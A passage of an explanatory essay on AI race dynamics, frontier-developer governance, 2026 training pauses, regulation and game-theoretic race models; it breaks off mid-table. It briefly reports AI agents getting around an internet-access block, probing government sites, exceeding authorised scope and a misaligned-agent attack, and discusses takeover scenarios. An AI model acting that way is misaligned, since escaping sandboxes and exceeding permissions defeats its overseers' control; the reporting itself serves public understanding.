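- *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

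Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune their models to do well on public ones. The lag is also measured from a closed model's release, although its developer may have used it internally for months. A fair estimate for late 2026 is therefore that open models are four to eight months behind released closed models, and further behind the best models inside the companies. The lag has been longer in the past. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama 3, reproduced GPT-4's abilities.

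### When it matters who is first

The risk of misuse by the public depends mostly on when a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Suppose a closed model becomes able to break into well-defended networks, and its developer gives access only to vetted users. If open-weight models follow six or seven months later, defenders have about that long to repair their systems. Attackers then need only enough computers to run a published model, so the catch-up formula, which includes the cost of training, would overestimate their wait. Developers of open-weight models could lengthen the delay by not publishing models with such abilities.

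The risk of an accident depends on both the leading developer and those that follow it. The first developer to build a system capable of disempowering humanity faces the danger with no earlier example to learn from. Even if its system is safe, any later developer can still make a fatal mistake with an equally capable one. Later developers might copy the leader's safety methods or skip them to save money, and whether having fewer developers would be safer depends partly on which they do.

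A decisive lead depends only on being far enough ahead of everyone else, so a small organisation that matches the 2026 frontier in 2030 does little to restrain whoever leads in 2030. Open-weight models could restrain company leaders who want to seize power with AI that nobody else has, but only if the models' lag behind the frontier were short compared with the time the leaders needed to turn their advantage into power. A four-month lag would matter far more during an intelligence explosion than it does now.

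### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI reports that the longest lead since then, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

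These figures count models, and a company often replaces its own record-holder, so the leading company changes much less often than the leading model. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, seven models set records from August 2025 to April 2026. Six came from OpenAI, and the other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, led for about three weeks.

Some changes in the lead are also smaller than the measurement error. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 points to 160. Epoch AI later re-estimated the scores and put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, with a margin of error of several points for each model. The two were effectively tied, which is still evidence against either company having a large lead, at least in the models they had released.

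### Monopoly, oligopoly or open contest

In a natural monopoly, one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. The high fixed cost of training makes AI more like a natural monopoly, but Korinek and Vipra point out that a growing market can support more developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers pay $200 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and that each developer must spend $40 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support five developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples, the market can support three developers if the surplus doubles and six if it quadruples.

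The AI market does not appear to have become a monopoly since 2023. In late 2023, OpenAI had a clear technical lead, and its models accounted for about 69% of spending on generative AI, including sales through Microsoft. A year later, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. xAI had reached the top three on a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as evidence that newcomers can enter the market if they are willing to spend enough.

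Almost no organisation meets that condition. The four highest-ranked developers in November 2024 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and all four were still competing near the frontier two years later. The frontier is closer to an oligopoly, a market with a few large suppliers, than to an open contest. These companies compete hard and the lead passes between them, but newcomers rarely join them. Competition is more open behind the frontier, where cheap training and published weights let many companies offer what the leaders offered months earlier.

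Economists usually study concentration to find out whether companies can overcharge their customers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, since efficient companies may have won more customers. The danger from a decisive technical lead is a different concern, and market share is a poor measure of it, because a company with modest sales could secretly have a far better model and a company with most of the customers might have no technical lead.

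The current oligopoly could still become a monopoly if AI took over most research and helped the leader more than its rivals. Early signs would be one company having the best public model for much longer than before and open-weight models falling further behind. A company that kept its best models to itself could pull ahead without either sign appearing, so outsiders would need to know which models it was using internally.

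## Who decides at the developers, and how free they are to choose

Only a few companies can build frontier models, and within each a small group makes the decisions that could cause or prevent a catastrophe. This group decides what to train, when to stop a training run, which models the company's own staff and AI agents may use, which to release, and whose instructions the models follow. At the five leading Western developers, the chief executive makes most of these decisions or chooses the people who do. The companies differ more in who could overrule him than in who decides.

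| Developer | Who runs it | Who could overrule him |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | A board chosen by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and the Foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A board on which an independent trust elects the majority |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Google's management and Alphabet's board (Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes) |
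| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Hardly anyone, because he holds most of the votes |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Hardly anyone, because he controls its parent company, SpaceX |

At Meta and xAI, restraint depends largely on the judgement of one man at each company. Google DeepMind has staff whose job is to advise on extreme risks, but they cannot overrule anyone. Dafoe, who now leads them, told 80,000 Hours that he left his research centre because he could advise Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg better from inside the company. He thinks a great deal depends at pivotal moments on who is in the room and what ideas they bring.

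### The trust, the founders and the board

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company's stock market listing, describes an unusual division of power between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven co-founders. The trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares this with the arrangements that keep Zuckerberg and Musk in control of their companies. Unlike them, Anthropic's founders must agree among themselves. Each has one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four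 of them control it if a simple majority decides.

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but it could replace directors until the board was willing to. As a safeguard for stockholders, a large enough majority of them could override the trustees, and the required majority grows over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

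OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees them. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that this committee would have the power to halt a release. Christiano, who has warned about an AI takeover, now sits on the Foundation's board.

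A board with the legal right to remove a chief executive may still be unable to make the decision last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. The board could not have kept the company together without him. Anthropic's trust has never tried to remove a chief executive, so nobody knows whether it would do better.

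The companies also write the rules on whom their models obey. OpenAI's published rules give its own instructions priority, followed by those of business customers and then those of ordinary users. Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Such rules protect people only if training makes the model follow them and nobody secretly changes them. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

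### Promises and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new policy it would do so only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve any change after consulting the trust, so the directors could have kept the pledge. Because Anthropic had imposed the pledge on itself, it could withdraw it when the disadvantages of keeping it seemed too great.

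OpenAI's pauses came after specific failures. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after the attack on Hugging Face. The pause covered reinforcement learning on models close to release and lasted two weeks, while OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

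In September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for the second time. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links this pause to agents that had examined American government websites. OpenAI attributed it to an agent that got around a block on internet access on 20 September. The company then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

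In November, OpenAI presented these decisions as the company's, without crediting any one person or committee. The board could have reversed them, and the safety committee could have stopped Altman if he had insisted on releasing the model. But withholding a model from the public does not by itself stop a company from using it internally. OpenAI has since cut its training systems off from the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

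### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of misaligned agents might behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

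He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the plan's evaluators. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI, while Musk replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public.

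Embedded evaluators would address a weakness in the companies' own safety reports. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators can report incidents and check whether a company keeps its promises. But they cannot stop a training run, and METR's report on Anthropic showed how much a company may remove from what evaluators publish.

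At the end of November, Amodei (2026) called for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced that Anthropic had already acted on its own. It had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones. Amodei denied that any particular incident had prompted the delay. The board could have overruled him, and the founders would have had a say in choosing some of its members.

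If Anthropic is three months ahead of its closest rival, a six-week delay loses it nearly half of that lead. The actual loss is smaller, because Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during the delay. But the decision went further than the February policy seemed to require. It also went further than Mowshowitz had expected, because he took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would do nothing on its own beyond admitting evaluators.

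Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can see when training starts. The company had also told investors in October that it was delaying a model for more than a month, so the November announcement was only partly new. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic still decides for itself when the model is safe enough to train.

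Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Amodei within hours by proposing a limit on how far AI may surpass humans, which companies could raise in stages as their safety methods improved. To reach the next stage, a company would have to show that it could handle that stage's risks, starting by showing that people can monitor what the model is doing. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

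### Laws and governments

The broadest American agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Several laws have more force:

| Law | What frontier developers must do | Penalty |
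|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| European Union's AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue; the European Commission can also restrict or recall a model |

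Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A $1 million fine would hardly change a decision about a new model, though the bad publicity might. At the same rate of revenue, a European Union fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. The European Union also has the stronger powers over release, but it can only keep a model out of its own market. None of these laws requires a company to get permission before it starts training.

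Amodei wants Congress to go much further and let a regulator block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve later ones. According to UA.News, he wants states to remain free to set stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm they cause.

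The American government can already act quickly, as it did when it imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5. None of Anthropic's trustees, founders or directors could prevent them. But Trump opposes a general slowdown. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, companies must register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public, so the state can decide what they release. Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's development.

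### Investors and employees

Anthropic's public shareholders have little voting influence over it. The company also warns them that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. So far they have not punished it for doing so. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Funds that track a major stock index also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the announcement.

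Anthropic's spending plans probably restrict it more than its shareholders' votes do. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic needs much more revenue to meet those commitments, and it needs better models to earn that revenue. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, self-improving AI is the core of the business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei wants the law to limit full self-improvement for everyone, which is consistent with the filing because such a limit would not put Anthropic behind.

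Employees have more influence than most shareholders because experienced researchers are scarce. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Employees can also sign open letters, speak to journalists or resign. They would lose much of this influence if AI did most of the research.

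In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on model training there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race towards self-improving superintelligence, and some of his colleagues publicly agreed with parts of his warning. Amodei's first essay appeared within days. In it, he gave other reasons for slowing down, so the resignation may not have influenced him.

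### How much choice competition leaves

Coxon's accusation implies that the companies could have acted differently. Their leaders often reply that slowing down alone would only let someone less careful win. The researchers Sharma and Monalisa argue in The Indian Express that this reasoning lets every company consider itself responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible. If the reasoning is right, competition leaves the few people who make the decisions little freedom to choose.

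Dafoe studied this question before he worked on AI, in a thesis on technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes society in ways people do not control. To the old objection that technology only opens a door and people choose whether to go through it, Dafoe answered that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. He thinks this helps explain why some long-term trends hardly seem to depend on anyone's wishes. For decades, for example, the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily enough to be predicted years in advance.

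Many historians and sociologists of technology disagree. When they study an invention closely, they find people with rival ideas and dead ends that nobody foresaw. The bicycle's design, for example, was not settled in advance. Critics apply the same argument to AI, objecting that calling its arrival inevitable discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe replies that people who want to shape history need a realistic picture of the obstacles, so that they can direct their effort where its effects will last. His employer could use this view to justify keeping up with its rivals, though that does not make the view wrong.

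The events of 2026 show that companies have some freedom. Competition seems to let the leaders choose how carefully they build each model, but not whether the next one gets built. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and cancelled a release. Anthropic, by Amodei's account, held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Both companies remained at the frontier, but neither has tried to stop for a year. With American and Chinese rivals only months behind, a company that did would probably lose its lead.

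Some of this pressure comes from the companies' own earlier choices, such as Anthropic's decision to commit hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. Amodei argues that a company at the front can pull others towards better safety practices, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz accepts that this strategy encourages rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices, but he considers those practices badly inadequate and says the strategy also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence.

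Companies would have much more freedom if they acted together. Fudan University describes a proposal for well-resourced laboratories in several countries to pause at the same time, provided that they could verify one another's compliance, so that none would fall behind another. American companies might break competition law if they agreed among themselves to hold back products. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support. The people who could decide on a long pause are therefore still few, but they include the leaders of the United States and China.

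### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Even a chief executive with plenty of freedom might not be the right person to decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and accepts that his concern is genuine. But he thinks people should respond to the warning by taking power away from Amodei, whose company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares at the time. Sharma and Monalisa argue that voters can remove a government but cannot see into an AI company or vote out its leaders, and that they should not have to rely on employees like Coxon to learn that something is wrong.

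Other critics think the idea of superintelligence strengthens the companies. If people believe an almost all-powerful machine is coming and that only a few experts can make it safe, they may give those experts money and deference that no ordinary software company would receive. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that developers use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability, while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They would prefer researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which engineers know how to test.

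Warnings could also lead to laws that benefit the companies that issued them. In 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October 2026, giving critics a new argument. One of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the draft, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. Requiring every company to slow down equally would keep the leader ahead, and Amodei himself argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

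The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. In his view, capture usually takes years and happens out of sight, whereas people are debating AI laws in public and most of them distrust the industry. The details of a bill are better evidence of capture than its supporters' motives. A law that overrode stricter state rules or protected developers from lawsuits would favour them, and Amodei's November proposals would do neither. His waiting periods would burden the most advanced companies most. It is harder to check whether Anthropic's lobbyists push for the same terms in private.

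Many people who warn of extinction want much tighter limits than the companies do. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which would end the leading developers' main project. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The belief that a few companies could decide humanity's future is at least as good a reason to restrain them as to trust them. Critics have a stronger case when they object to particular executives who use the danger to argue that they should build the technology themselves.

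Some evidence suggests that warnings of catastrophe don't distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Because legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, warnings could still draw both away from present harms even if the public keeps worrying about them.

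## Whether fewer developers would make the outcome safer

Governments can influence how many organisations build frontier AI. They can merge companies into a national project, let large developers buy small ones, or help new competitors start. With fewer developers, each would have less reason to rush but would hold more power, and fewer outsiders could check its work.

### A race in which caution costs speed

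Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, made a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It has four variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's ability, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- s is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

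The team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its capability and s is its level of precautions. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Going from full precautions to none raises a team's score by 1. If µ is 2, the difference in capability between the most and least able teams can be up to 2, or twice that gain.

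Suppose first that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster in those cases, which costs it ε/n. When the gain equals the cost, no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. It gives

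s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if µ is at least en. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with the enmity between them.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for better-informed teams. If each team knows only its own ability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). If all the teams know one another's abilities, the ablest team wins and chooses s = ∆/e, where ∆ is its lead over the second. At that level, the second team would not gain enough from winning to justify the extra risk. In both cases s cannot exceed 1. With µ at 2, the chances of disaster are:

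| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to drop precautions to stay ahead. Teams without this information choose a more moderate level of safety.

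Adding teams does not always increase the danger. If ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

These results depend on strong assumptions: the teams choose their safety level once, the first to finish takes the whole prize, and a careless team that comes second does no harm. In reality, a later developer could still cause a disaster after the first had succeeded safely. A Lawfare article also disputes the idea of a race because knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up often helps its competitors catch up. A company that expects this has less to gain by neglecting safety.

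### Rivals that can wait or respond

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, drop the assumption that competitors choose only once. In their model, states decide whether to deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they have learned to make it safer. A state that is far behind the leader, or only moderately hostile to it, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a very hostile state that is only a little behind may take the risk because it has a real chance of winning, and the shared danger falls if that state catches up. An attempt to reduce the number of competitors could therefore increase the danger if it left a hostile rival slightly behind but still competing.

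Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase risk. A state might have a powerful weapon with a 30% chance of causing a disaster and a weaker version with a 5% chance, and choose to deploy the weaker one. If researchers then reduce the danger of the powerful weapon to 15%, the state may switch to it, tripling the risk. This can happen only while competitors are avoiding the most dangerous version. If they already use it, making it safer reduces the risk.

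There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of players choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moved a player forward by 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' attitudes to risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction.

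When Fernández Domingos and Han explored the data further, they found that players chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. The evidence about opponents is fairly strong, but the effect of being behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer could endanger everyone.

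Information can have the opposite effect when competitors can respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. The firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high, without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

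Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, teams could not react to one another, so information only gave them reasons to take risks. The leading AI companies can react to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant to them than the 2013 model's. This supports letting outsiders inspect unreleased models.

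### How much danger another developer adds

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider an industry with a fixed amount of resources. The more firms share those resources, the more the industry spends on speed and the less on safety. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation but still invest billions in building it.

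Limits on computing power would not necessarily have to be tighter if there were fewer firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few competitors, giving each one more resources can reduce the danger, because they spend some of the increase on safety. They also see merit in a public project that puts safety before speed, since private firms may respond by becoming more careful.

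*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar problem in the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains by getting through this period first, but considers only part of the danger its speed creates, because a catastrophe would also harm the other labs.

| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
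|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs follow a common limit on research | 69 months | 6% |

Gan fitted the model to a 75% risk taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures are not forecasts. If he starts from 25% instead, the common limit reduces the risk to about 4%. Comparing the rows is more useful than any single figure. Removing one of three labs lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a limit that binds all three lowers it by 69. If Gan is even roughly right, the rules that developers follow matter more than whether there are two or three of them.

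A lab that slows down alone achieves much less. When one of Gan's three labs adopts the slow pace, the others reduce research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that one company's credible promise to be careful would slow the rest. The White House Accord calls for audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

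### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers can be more dangerous than one even if they are not racing. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each developer that could release it has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. One mistake is enough, so the chance that somebody releases it is

1 − 0.9^n.

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one makes this error is 10% with one developer, 19% with two, 41% with five and 65% with ten. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, because the developers may all be careful and well-meaning, but the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If competition also raised each developer's chance of error to 20%, the figure for five developers would be 67%.

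The calculation assumes that developers make mistakes independently. Five companies that relied on the same faulty safety test would tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance of a wrong release would be closer to 10%. Companies might also learn from one another's warnings.

The curse comes from the power to act alone, not from the number of people who judge. If five developers had to decide by majority vote, and each still had an independent 10% chance of error, the chance of a wrong release would be about 0.9%, so they would be safer than one developer deciding alone, whose chance would be 10%. Requiring all five to agree to a release would reduce the chance to 0.001%, but any one of them could then block a safe and useful model. If each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to such a model, at least one would object 41% of the time.

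### The case for and against a single project

The strongest reason to want one dominant project is that the world might need an actor able to stop everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that superintelligence leads to the discovery of a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build. They suggest people might then prefer a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage. If countries failed to cooperate, that actor could stabilise the world, perhaps by taking control of the dangerous technology or setting up a system to detect anyone who tried to use it.

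Merging the Western developers would end the race between them and let them pool their safety research, but the combined project would still have Chinese competitors. If the merger made China more afraid of losing, it might intensify the race between the countries.

A single project would also have no comparable organisation to check it. Today, a rival can notice that a company's safety claims look wrong, and a researcher who objects to one company's conduct can join another. In a merged project, one mistaken theory of alignment could affect every frontier model, and a thief would need to break into only one place to steal the best models. Anyone who wanted to seize power would need to capture only one organisation, and there would be no other frontier developer to resist.

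Forethought suggests ways to make a single project less dangerous, in case the first project to build human-level general AI becomes a world government. Several democratic countries would run it together, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because otherwise a country might gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years, as the original agreement for the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty.

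Forethought would exclude authoritarian countries from the multinational project. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%. Even 31% is a reason not to rely on voters alone to protect the arrangement. Forethought says the possibility of a world government makes these features more attractive, but does not claim that a multinational project would be best overall.

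People around the world could also own part of the companies that build advanced AI without those companies merging, an arrangement Bostrom calls open global investment. In the terms of the 2013 model, this would reduce enmity, because people would lose less from a rival's success if they owned some of its shares. When µ is 2 and five teams know one another's abilities, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 45%.

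Wider share ownership spreads a company's profits more easily than control over it. Anthropic's public shareholders have little voting power, so spreading ownership of such a company more widely would do little to stop its leaders from misusing it. A government could also seize the company or cancel foreigners' shares just when the shares became most valuable.

### The case for many developers

The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up with family stories of the government lying to its citizens. In an interview in *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) compares AI with the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone rather than with nuclear weapons. Pope Alexander VI warned in 1501 that printing could spread serious evils and wanted full control over the presses. Naam sees the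 same impulse in proposals to restrict AI to a few trusted organisations.

Part of Naam's argument is that everyone who runs a website or a power station needs to find its weaknesses before attackers do, and broad access to AI lets them do it themselves. He expects break-ins to get worse in the near term, because attackers adapt faster than defenders can install fixes, but thinks defenders have the advantage in the long run. He also wants developers to use one another's AI systems to check their own. He thinks competition between several closed models would be much less risky than a single laboratory, and that open-weight models would further reduce the danger of monopoly.

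Yann LeCun also fears centralised control, because AI "will mediate all of our information diet" (quoted in TVW). A company or government that controlled the only good assistant could influence what billions of people read and believe without force. People who could switch between several assistants would be harder to mislead in this way.

Gan's model gives the pluralists some unexpected support. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by rushing, and they would slow to the pace of the common limit. However, real labs publish late and keep some work secret. The model also leaves out foreign rivals and covers only the danger that AI escapes human control, not what criminals might do with the published discoveries.

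Misuse is the most obvious objection to wide access. Naam points out that many attackers use closed models whose safeguards they have broken, so secrecy does not keep AI away from criminals. But a company can close an attacker's account and improve its safeguards, whereas nobody can recall a published model. Wide access would also probably help attackers more in biology than in computing, where defenders can respond faster. Naam replies that every technology has caused damage and that the proposed controls could lead to totalitarian rule. That argument is good against total surveillance but weaker against withholding a few dangerous biological capabilities.

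Having many systems also provides little protection if they share the same flaws, as the Go programs did. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that similar technology also makes firms more likely to release products too early. An industry of near-identical models could therefore have both the pressure of competition and the weaknesses of a single system.

Naam says he would change his mind if he really believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". People who accept Carlsmith's estimate, or Christiano's higher ones, think that systems developers may soon build could pose such a risk. Much of the disagreement about how many developers there should be is therefore about how dangerous AI would be even if nobody used it to do harm.

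But even someone who came to share that fear would not have to support a single project. Several developers could remain as checks on one another while a binding rule limited their speed and prevented any of them from going ahead alone. They would still have to stay close together, which Cotra's proposal to give outsiders access to companies' internal models might help to achieve. Each number of developers has different weaknesses:

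| Developers | Accident | Misuse by outsiders | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | It has time to be careful if it has no foreign rival, but nobody comparable can catch its mistakes | Easiest to prevent, though one theft could expose the best model | Most dangerous, because whoever controls the project has no equal |
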